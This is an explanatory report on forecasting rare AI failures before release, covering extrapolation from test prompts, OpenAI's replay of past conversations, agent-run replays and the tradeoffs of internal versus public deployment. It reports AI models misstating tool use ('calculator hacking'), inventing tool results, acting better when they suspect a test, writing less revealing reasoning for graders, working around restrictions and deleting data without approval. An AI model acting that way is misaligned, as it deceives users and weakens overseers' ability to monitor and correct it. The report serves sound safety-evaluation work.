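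Across all the tests that forecast the worst prompt's elicitation probability, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer falsely confident. The table gives average errors as factors, so a factor of 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

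| What the researchers forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, so a developer who looks only for dangerous prompts can miss the risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

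Forecasts can also make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks by a cheap model or fewer by an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in most cases. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

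The tests leave doubts about using the method for a real release. To save computing time, most of them measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. A smaller test looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer, and there the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half. The larger prompt sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, while a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic was 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test.

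### When the small test misses a whole group

The forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the method's errors mathematically and finds that it usually predicts too much risk, because of how it fits a line to a few top scores. This fits the result that only 34% of forecasts were too low, since an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But even when the mix is the same, the forecast can be far too low if the test is small and contains no prompts from a rare, dangerous group.

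One example uses a program that finds its way across a grid. Most grids had no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 were full of them. A test set of about 100 grids contained 0.15 trap-filled grids on average, so it had an 86% chance of containing none. A larger set, representing use after release, contained three on average and had a 95% chance of containing at least one. A forecast from the small set would usually be based only on grids without traps.

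They found the same problem in a language model that had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderate attempts to extract it, and a few were much stronger attacks. In one illustration, the worst prompt was forecast to have a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the true chance was 93%.

Better mathematics cannot reveal a group of dangerous prompts that a test missed entirely. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and none of them comes from such a group. The results would be the same if the group did not exist, so any forecast based only on those results would be the same too. Anthropic compares this to a lake where the temperature drops suddenly at some depth, which measurements taken above that depth would not show.

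The 0.01% of ChatGPT messages that show signs of possible psychosis or mania are one such group. A random test of 1,000 messages would have a 90% chance of containing none, and testers would learn little from the other messages about how the model responds to someone who is delusional.

Importance sampling has the same weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the altered source has to cover every region where failures occur, and that building one generally requires the information the method is supposed to provide. Testers who steer a model towards insults will learn a lot about how often it insults people but very little about how often it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

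Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures follow a more predictable pattern. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error for the worst prompt about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training data included the same kind of strong attack that appeared in the final test, with different passwords, so the experiment does not show whether retraining helps with a kind of prompt that nobody thought to include. In real conversations from WildChat, the researchers also found that rare, extreme cases followed very different patterns depending on what they measured, so a forecast that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

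A developer can find a missing group by sampling more widely, through a larger trial, public use or replaying past conversations. By the rule of three, finding a group that makes up one message in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random messages.

A new idea about what to test can make a failure much easier to find, whether the idea comes from a pharmacist who knows a medicine's local brand name or from a user's complaint. Developers who know about a type of request, such as medical emergencies, can test it heavily and adjust the results for its share of real use, but they still need records of what people send to estimate that share.

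## Can replaying old conversations stand in for new users?

Replaying old conversations to a new model can reveal many of the failures its users would encounter, as long as those failures are fairly common and people keep asking for similar things. It is a poor way to find failures that are very rare or depend on new kinds of request. It also relies on public use to supply the conversations. OpenAI tested the method on ChatGPT in 2026 under the name *deployment simulation*. Most of the forecast rates were close to those it measured after release, but a few were far off.

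### How replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Give this opening to the new model and let it write the next answer.
3. Run an automated search through the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
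5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a lasagne recipe and then asked how to stretch it to feed nine people. The new model receives the first request, the old model's recipe and the follow-up, and answers only the follow-up.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were banned content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

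The sample left out business accounts, Codex, people who do not let OpenAI learn from their data, Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, products built on the API and any conversation with an attached file. The replays could therefore have missed a model's errors in reading attached spreadsheets.

The researchers registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates. The first set came before the model's release, and the second, made with an improved method, came after it. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

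### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
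|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which cover only banned content and reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show a change. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 for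 replay against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts.

Replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know before release which rates will change that much, so it cannot rely on replay only for those.

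OpenAI now partly avoids this problem by replaying the same conversations to both the old model and the new one, so that errors affecting both roughly cancel out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, used this comparison to forecast that banned sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that bad answers on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The company decided that the forecast rise did not materially change the model's overall risk. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release with evidence from forecasts fixed before anyone had seen the outcome.

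A close match between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that either rate is correct, because the same grader produces both. If it misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate. To detect some kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning as evidence of intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this later model is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, which makes such a grader less reliable.

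### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For example, when asked to work out a percentage, it might enter the calculation in the browser and present the result as something it had looked up. The answer could be correct, but the response misstated where the answer came from.

No earlier model had done this, so the conversations with GPT-5 contained no examples. But many users had asked GPT-5 questions that involved arithmetic, and the behaviour appeared when the researchers gave the openings of those conversations to GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues concluded that their automated search would have found it before release. Replay can reveal a failure that is new to the model if old requests trigger it.

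The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The search also covered only misalignment, roughly meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended. GPT-5.1 had also started to mention goblins more often, but a search for misalignment would probably not have flagged that change.

The method's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11 per 100,000 would have given a much closer estimate. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, the predicted rate would produce about three cases and the real rate about 70. If the behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the search could easily have missed it.

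Most of this error came from the conditions of the replay. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to it and compared the results with what it had originally done, and the largest mismatches remained. They suspect the main cause was that the replays ran through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real conditions, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

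Replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, contained no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misalignment. The improved method makes this more reassuring than it would have been for GPT-5.4. But when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations as a check, the rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and several of the errors were too large to be due to chance.

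### How rare a failure replay can find

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which matches the size of three of its four samples. A failure at that rate would occur on average once in 200,000 replays, but 12,500 times a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

Discovering a new failure mode takes more cases than measuring a known one. Before searching real GPT-5.4 conversations from after its release, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misalignment would have to be for them to be confident of catching it. They assumed the search would recognise anything that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A failure that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so in a sample of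 700,000 it would have to occur at a rate of one in 35,000 (0.00286%).

The search found nothing new, which suggests that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment above that rate in the sampled traffic. This conclusion assumes that ten cases are enough for the search to succeed, and calculator hacking is the only example that supports that assumption. Under the same assumptions, replaying 200,000 conversations before release would rule out only new failures more common than one in 10,000.

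Replaying more conversations would reveal rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it would take 30 million replays. ChatGPT received that many messages in about 17 minutes in mid-2025, so there would be enough conversations even with the exclusions. The cost would come from generating 30 million answers and having another model grade each one. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the rate afterwards. This is a form of importance sampling, so it helps only if someone knows which conversations are likely to go wrong.

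### Why replay needs a large public

One advantage of real conversations over invented prompts is that they contain few signs of a test. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conversations from ordinary evaluations.

Second, replayed conversations reflect the variety of the people who wrote them. Nearly every conversation in a random sample from hundreds of millions of users comes from a different person, so 200,000 replays count as almost 200,000 independent uses, far more than if they came from a few thousand people.

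Old conversations reflect what people asked of the older model, however. This mattered little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model can run a small company's accounts for a week, no past conversation will open with a request to do so, because nobody had reason to ask.

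Each replay also stops after the new model gives one answer. The conversation before it may contain 50 exchanges, but the old model wrote all the replies. If the new model tended to encourage a delusion slowly over hundreds of messages, the replay would start from a conversation in which it had not done so. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates for the 20 categories as a whole, but that is a weak test of slow failures.

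Replay can also miss faults in the product around the model. The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and a replay that generated the next answer straight away would not have triggered it.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public dataset. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers for 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

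Some old requests are as good as recent ones at exposing new failures. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. The newest of those conversations were more than a year older than the model, but people were already asking chatbots for help with sums in 2023.

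WildChat did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. By one raw measure, errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such a collection includes few situations like those an agent faces when it has to search files, run programs and report on its progress.

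These results do not isolate the effect of the conversations' age, because WildChat's users were never typical of the public and their conversations would probably have differed from ChatGPT's even in 2023. Still, a factor of 2.44 is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. Outsiders can also use the collection to compare models from rival companies, as Sheahan and Carroll did with 15 models from four developers. They caution that the OpenAI model that judged the answers may have favoured OpenAI's models.

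### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat, because each step can change files or send requests to other systems. Repeating a task with an untested model could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, giving it access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

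Researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs that OpenAI staff had started and GPT-5.4 had carried out. To check realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of it.

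Replays of staff work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious actions that users had not approved, such as deleting cloud data, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real staff use, it saw an increase of about the predicted size.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

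Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions in this kind of work is below about one in 18,000, if the monitor detects them and the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same engineers are probably not independent, which would make the true limit higher. OpenAI treats these replays as evidence about risk inside the company, because its staff use the model differently from the public.

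### When the supply ages or stops

A developer that keeps serving the public can keep replacing its stored conversations with newer ones. Williams and colleagues suggest using the newest, because rates of misbehaviour often drift within the life of a single model. If the public service shrank or closed, or privacy rules blocked access to the records, the developer would have to keep replaying increasingly old conversations.

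Such a collection would stay useful for failures that old requests can trigger, but its forecasts would gradually become less accurate as people's requests change. Suppose a failure affects one in 10,000 responses to the kinds of request in the collection and one in 1,000 responses to newer kinds. Once the newer kinds make up a tenth of all use, the real rate is 1.9 in 10,000, but the forecast is still 1 in 10,000. For a failure that only the newer requests trigger, the forecast is zero, however many old conversations the developer replays.

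Without new public conversations, the developer would also lose its means of checking the replay method, so errors could go unnoticed. When GPT-5.4 went on to answer real users, OpenAI learned that it had underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, and it traced the error by comparing replays with those users' conversations.

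## What is lost, and what is gained, when far fewer people use a model?

A developer that lets only its own staff use a model will find fewer of the model's failures, but the failures it misses will hurt fewer people. Which effect matters more depends largely on how much harm a single occurrence of a failure can do.

Two invented cases illustrate the difference in exposure. In the wide case, the public uses a model a billion times a day for 180 days. In the narrow case, a company's staff and the agents they run use a model a million times a day for 30 days before a successor replaces it. The wide case has 180 billion uses and the narrow case has 30 million, a 6,000-fold difference.

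### Where the loss comes from

Under the even spread, where every tenfold increase in use uncovers ten more failure modes, a 6,000-fold increase uncovers 10 × log₁₀(6,000), or about 38 more. If people noticed every failure, they would find about 95 modes in the wide case and about 57 in the narrow case.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the loss can be split between its two causes. The narrow model gets a thousandth as many uses a day, which reduces the number of failure modes found by 30. It also lasts a sixth as long, which reduces the number by about eight more.

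Neither figure accounts for the kinds of user missing from the staff. If a fifth of all failure modes occur only in circumstances that no employee is in, staff would find 46 modes instead of 57, and the total loss would be about 49. The fifth is a guess, and the true share could be much larger.

| Cause | Modes lost | What could recover them |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth as many uses a day | 30 | More use, or better detection |
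| A sixth of the lifetime | 8 | Successors with the same faults |
| No users in the right circumstances | 11 | Different users, or testers who think of the circumstances |

Better detection can make up for about half of the loss. If staff notice 10% of failures and the public notices 0.1%, the effective gap in exposure shrinks from 6,000-fold to 60-fold, and the combined loss from fewer uses and a shorter lifetime falls from 38 failure modes to 18.

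The loss from shorter lifetimes depends on how much each model inherits from the last. If successors inherit every fault, six models that each last 30 days give the staff 180 days of experience with the same failure modes, and nothing is lost. If they inherit none, the search starts again every month. Real models fall in between. The goblin habit persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, while calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1.

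A short lifetime also hides failures that take time to show. By the time someone learns that a chatbot's tax advice was wrong, the model that gave it may be gone, and the developer would have to work out whether the current model makes the same mistake.

Even if employees used the model 180 billion times, they would still miss the 19 failure modes that depend on users who are not among them. But they would find some failures that the public could not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal system may also be able to run code on company servers or change production systems.

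Each of the 38 modes is rare, so they would seldom affect the staff. After 30 million uses, the unfound modes together cause about one failure in every seven million uses, or roughly one a week for the staff. But if the company then opened the same model to the public, about 15 modes would appear for the first time on the first day. If the developer repaired nothing that day, the modes the staff had not found would cause about 145 failures.

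These losses are greater if rare failure modes far outnumber common ones. Under the steep spread, wide use reveals 77 times as many modes as narrow use. The narrowly used model still has about 75 failures per million uses, compared with one for the widely used model.

### How long a failure takes to surface

The average wait before someone notices a failure and tells the developer is

average days until discovery = 1 / (*p* × *d* × uses per day)

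Suppose a failure affects one use in 10 million, and each failure has a 1% chance of being detected and reported. On average, one use in a billion then leads to a report. The average wait for a report is one day at a billion uses a day and 1,000 days at a million. For a 95% chance of a report, the developer would have to wait about three times as long, which is three days at a billion uses a day and more than eight years at a million. If the developer needs five reports to see a pattern, the average wait is five times as long as for one report at either level of use.

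The narrow model lasts only 30 days before a successor arrives, so the chance that any of the staff would report this failure in that time is 3%. Yet they would run into it about three times on average, with a 95% chance of running into it at least once.

If staff were more careful and reported half of the failures they met, the average wait would fall from 1,000 days to 20, and the chance of discovery within the model's lifetime would rise from 3% to 78%.

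### Harm before the fix

With a detection chance of 1%, a failure happens about 100 times on average before anyone reports it, however many people use the model. It then continues while the developer finds the cause and fixes it:

occurrences before the fix ≈ 1/*d* + (*p* × uses per day × days needed for the fix)

Suppose the fix takes three days, about as long as OpenAI needed to deal with the flattering GPT-4o update. At a billion uses a day, a one-in-10-million failure happens 100 times a day, so the delay adds 300 occurrences. At a million uses a day, it adds 0.3 on average. Including the roughly 100 occurrences before the delay, the totals are about 400 and 100.

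The delay matters most for common failures. A failure that affects one use in 1,000 would happen three million times in three days of wide use, compared with 3,000 times among staff. Staff could find it quickly, because 100,000 uses would produce one report on average and they make that many in under two and a half hours. Exposing the public to the failure would therefore teach the developer almost nothing extra.

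The rare failure would occur about three times in the narrow model's 30-day lifetime, instead of 400. But if the developer widely releases a successor that inherits the failure, the public will experience the 400 occurrences then. Keeping a model narrow only postpones this harm unless the developer uses the time to find the failure in another way.

Postponement is not worthwhile when a failure is mild and reversible. Suppose a chatbot drops a paragraph from a letter it is editing, and the user still has the original. If nobody ever reported the failure, it would happen 18,000 times over the wide model's 180 days. Finding and fixing it would prevent about 17,600 of those, and the 400 people who lost a paragraph could recover it from their originals.

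The calculation changes when one occurrence could be catastrophic, because the developer then needs to keep the failure from happening at all. Suppose the failure affects one use in ten billion. In the wide case, it would happen about 18 times in 180 days, with the first after about ten days on average. In the narrow case, the chance that it ever happens is about 0.3%. People would certainly notice the failure, but too late to prevent the harm. Narrow use is clearly better here, provided each use is no more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

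Some failures are irreversible for one person without being catastrophic for society, such as a chatbot's dangerous reply to someone who is suicidal. A hundred of these before the first report is unacceptable at any scale. Better detection reduces that number, but changing how many people use the model does not. If monitoring caught half of such replies, the average number before discovery would be two.

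### Releasing in stages

Developers can also release a model to a small share of users and then expand. At 1% of the wide case's traffic, the model gets 10 million uses a day. The one-in-10-million failure then takes about 100 days to discover, but a three-day delay before the fix adds only three occurrences instead of 300. A staged release therefore reduces the harm done while developers fix the failure, but about 100 occurrences still happen before they discover it.

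Few developers would wait 100 days. A more realistic plan might be a week at 1%, a week at 10%, and then everyone. The chance that someone would report this failure is 7% in the first week and 54% by the end of the second, so the failure would reach the full public unreported almost half the time.

Releasing a model in stages works much better for more common failures. A failure that affects one use in 100,000 would take about a day to be reported at 1% of traffic. If the fix took three days, the failure would happen about 400 times before it was fixed, compared with about 30,000 times if everyone had the model from the start. If each occurrence has a 1% chance of being detected, a week at 1% of traffic gives a 95% chance of at least one report of any failure more common than one in 230,000 uses.

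A small random sample of the public also includes most of the public's variety. On a service with 500 million users, a 1% sample is five million people. About 500 of them would have a circumstance that affects one person in 10,000, which is more than any company could find among its staff.

However, stages catch only failures that the developer can notice. OpenAI had tested its flattering update on a small share of users, who liked it. A short stage also cannot reveal harm that builds up over months. If developers start replacing models every 30 days, they will have no time for a stage long enough to find rare failures.

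### A long-running model at OpenAI

A small group can find failures quickly when each use has a high chance of producing one. In 2026, for example, a limited number of OpenAI's staff used a long-running model that misbehaved in ways the company's evaluations had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

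OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had become worse at this during long runs. It built a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of staff tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. However, a few weeks of limited use can rule out only fairly common failures. Improvements on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that a few incidents can improve testing.

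OpenAI did not publish a failure rate, but a simple calculation shows why a few users can be enough to find a rare failure. If each step of a task has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a run of 5,000 steps has a 39% chance of containing at least one failure, and six such runs have a 95% chance between them. One employee who leaves an agent working every night could complete six runs in a week. With a chatbot that takes a single step per conversation, reaching the same 95% chance would take about 30,000 conversations, and so thousands of casual users.

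The chance of detection was probably high as well. In one incident, the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was working around a restriction. Mowshowitz called developers "absurdly lucky" that models have given such warnings. He pointed out that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier safeguards caught the incidents only afterwards. In his view, the remedies mostly stop the model's attempts from succeeding without removing its inclination to try. The same few employees might not notice if a later model had the same inclination and hid it.

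### Models for selected users

Developers can give a model to chosen outsiders, a step between staff use and full public release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under *Project Glasswing*, the company offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were to use it for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

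If a typical task cost $50, those credits would pay for two million tasks, enough for a 95% chance of seeing any given failure that occurs more than about once in 670,000 tasks. But nearly all of these tasks would be security work by professionals, so they would reveal little about how the model responds to a lonely teenager or a farmer with a tax problem.

Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In June 2026, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of this class of model with added safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

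The company has kept that division with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos is available only to security teams and life scientists whose organisations Anthropic has vetted. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

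This arrangement recovers much of what narrow release loses. Millions of people can expose faults in the model that both versions share, and a repair can benefit both. Only a smaller group can expose failures in the areas that Fable blocks, where a single failure could do the most harm. The calculations above roughly support this arrangement, although it relies on safeguards that could fail.

Anthropic also requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for safety problems, which should make failures more likely to be detected. But if a customer notices a failure six weeks later, Anthropic may no longer have the conversation. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor records in the customer's own infrastructure, which would leave it with fewer conversations to study or replay.

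### If the strongest models stay inside

Use by only a few people may become normal for the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

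The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces, secure hosting and legal questions, and this work delays the company's own research. New releases may also become unpopular if they threaten jobs. As progress speeds up, a delay of a few months will mean a larger gap in ability.

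Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Building on this, Patel would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days first. He argues that this would help developers improve alignment, and that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public should trust them even less when the model is helping to train its successor.

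Limiting a model to staff leads to fewer failures, but it may not make the model safer. A failure by an agent that can alter company systems or a successor's training data could be far worse than one in a chat. If a single internal use can do 1,000 times as much damage as a public one, cutting the number of uses a thousandfold does not reduce the overall risk.

If companies lost outside users, they would also lose a source of correction. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that models for external customers are more likely to go through several phases of testing and to benefit from diverse users' feedback. It says companies will probably discover problems in their internal systems mainly after something has gone wrong, though it acknowledges that outsiders know little about what happens inside. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits that prediction.

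Outside users can also put pressure on a company that already knows about a problem. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update only after the public complained, although its own testers already had doubts. Employees who object to an internal model don't have public pressure to help them, and some told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

The opposing case is that internal use is now very heavy and takes place where the most serious failures would occur. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites the company's filing for its stock market listing, which shows that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use at list prices grew more than 250-fold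 between January and September. Neely cautions that this value is notional, since Anthropic does not pay itself list prices.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (Adam Yedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter's estimate that about a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own. If so, losing every outside user would cut the volume of use by a factor of three. Under the even spread, testers would then miss only about five failure modes, compared with 30 for a thousandfold cut. But this comparison overstates how well internal use can replace public use, because one agent run can consume as much computing as thousands of short chats. A third of the volume could therefore be a tiny fraction of the separate conversations and come from a tiny fraction of the people.

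Someone also has to notice the failures. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If agent work grows 250-fold and people read no more than before, the share they read falls 250-fold and they see about the same number of failures. Only automated monitoring can keep up with this growth, and Anthropic's employees now spend time building tools to watch what their agents do.

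Outside evaluators could replace some of the lost scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan in which they would come from several organisations, have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, and report incidents. This could make failures more likely to be detected and harder to ignore, but a few evaluators will not add much use or bring in the circumstances of millions of users.

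Yedidia found most of Patel's essay convincing but doubted that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. The doubt is reasonable, since even billions of ordinary chats reveal little about an agent that trains other models. Patel also allows that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, in which case a public trial would include none of that work. It could still reveal general faults, such as dishonesty about finished tasks, that might also appear in research.

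Anthropic has adopted a much shorter waiting period that is not tied to public release. It has committed not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate.

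For finding failures, who uses the model during the wait matters more than how long the wait lasts. With the even spread and perfect detection, staff in the narrow case would reveal about 54 failure modes in 14 days and 62 in 90 days, while the public would reveal about 84 in 14 days. But developers also need time to understand what they find. Four of the six public failures described earlier took 15 days or more to fix.
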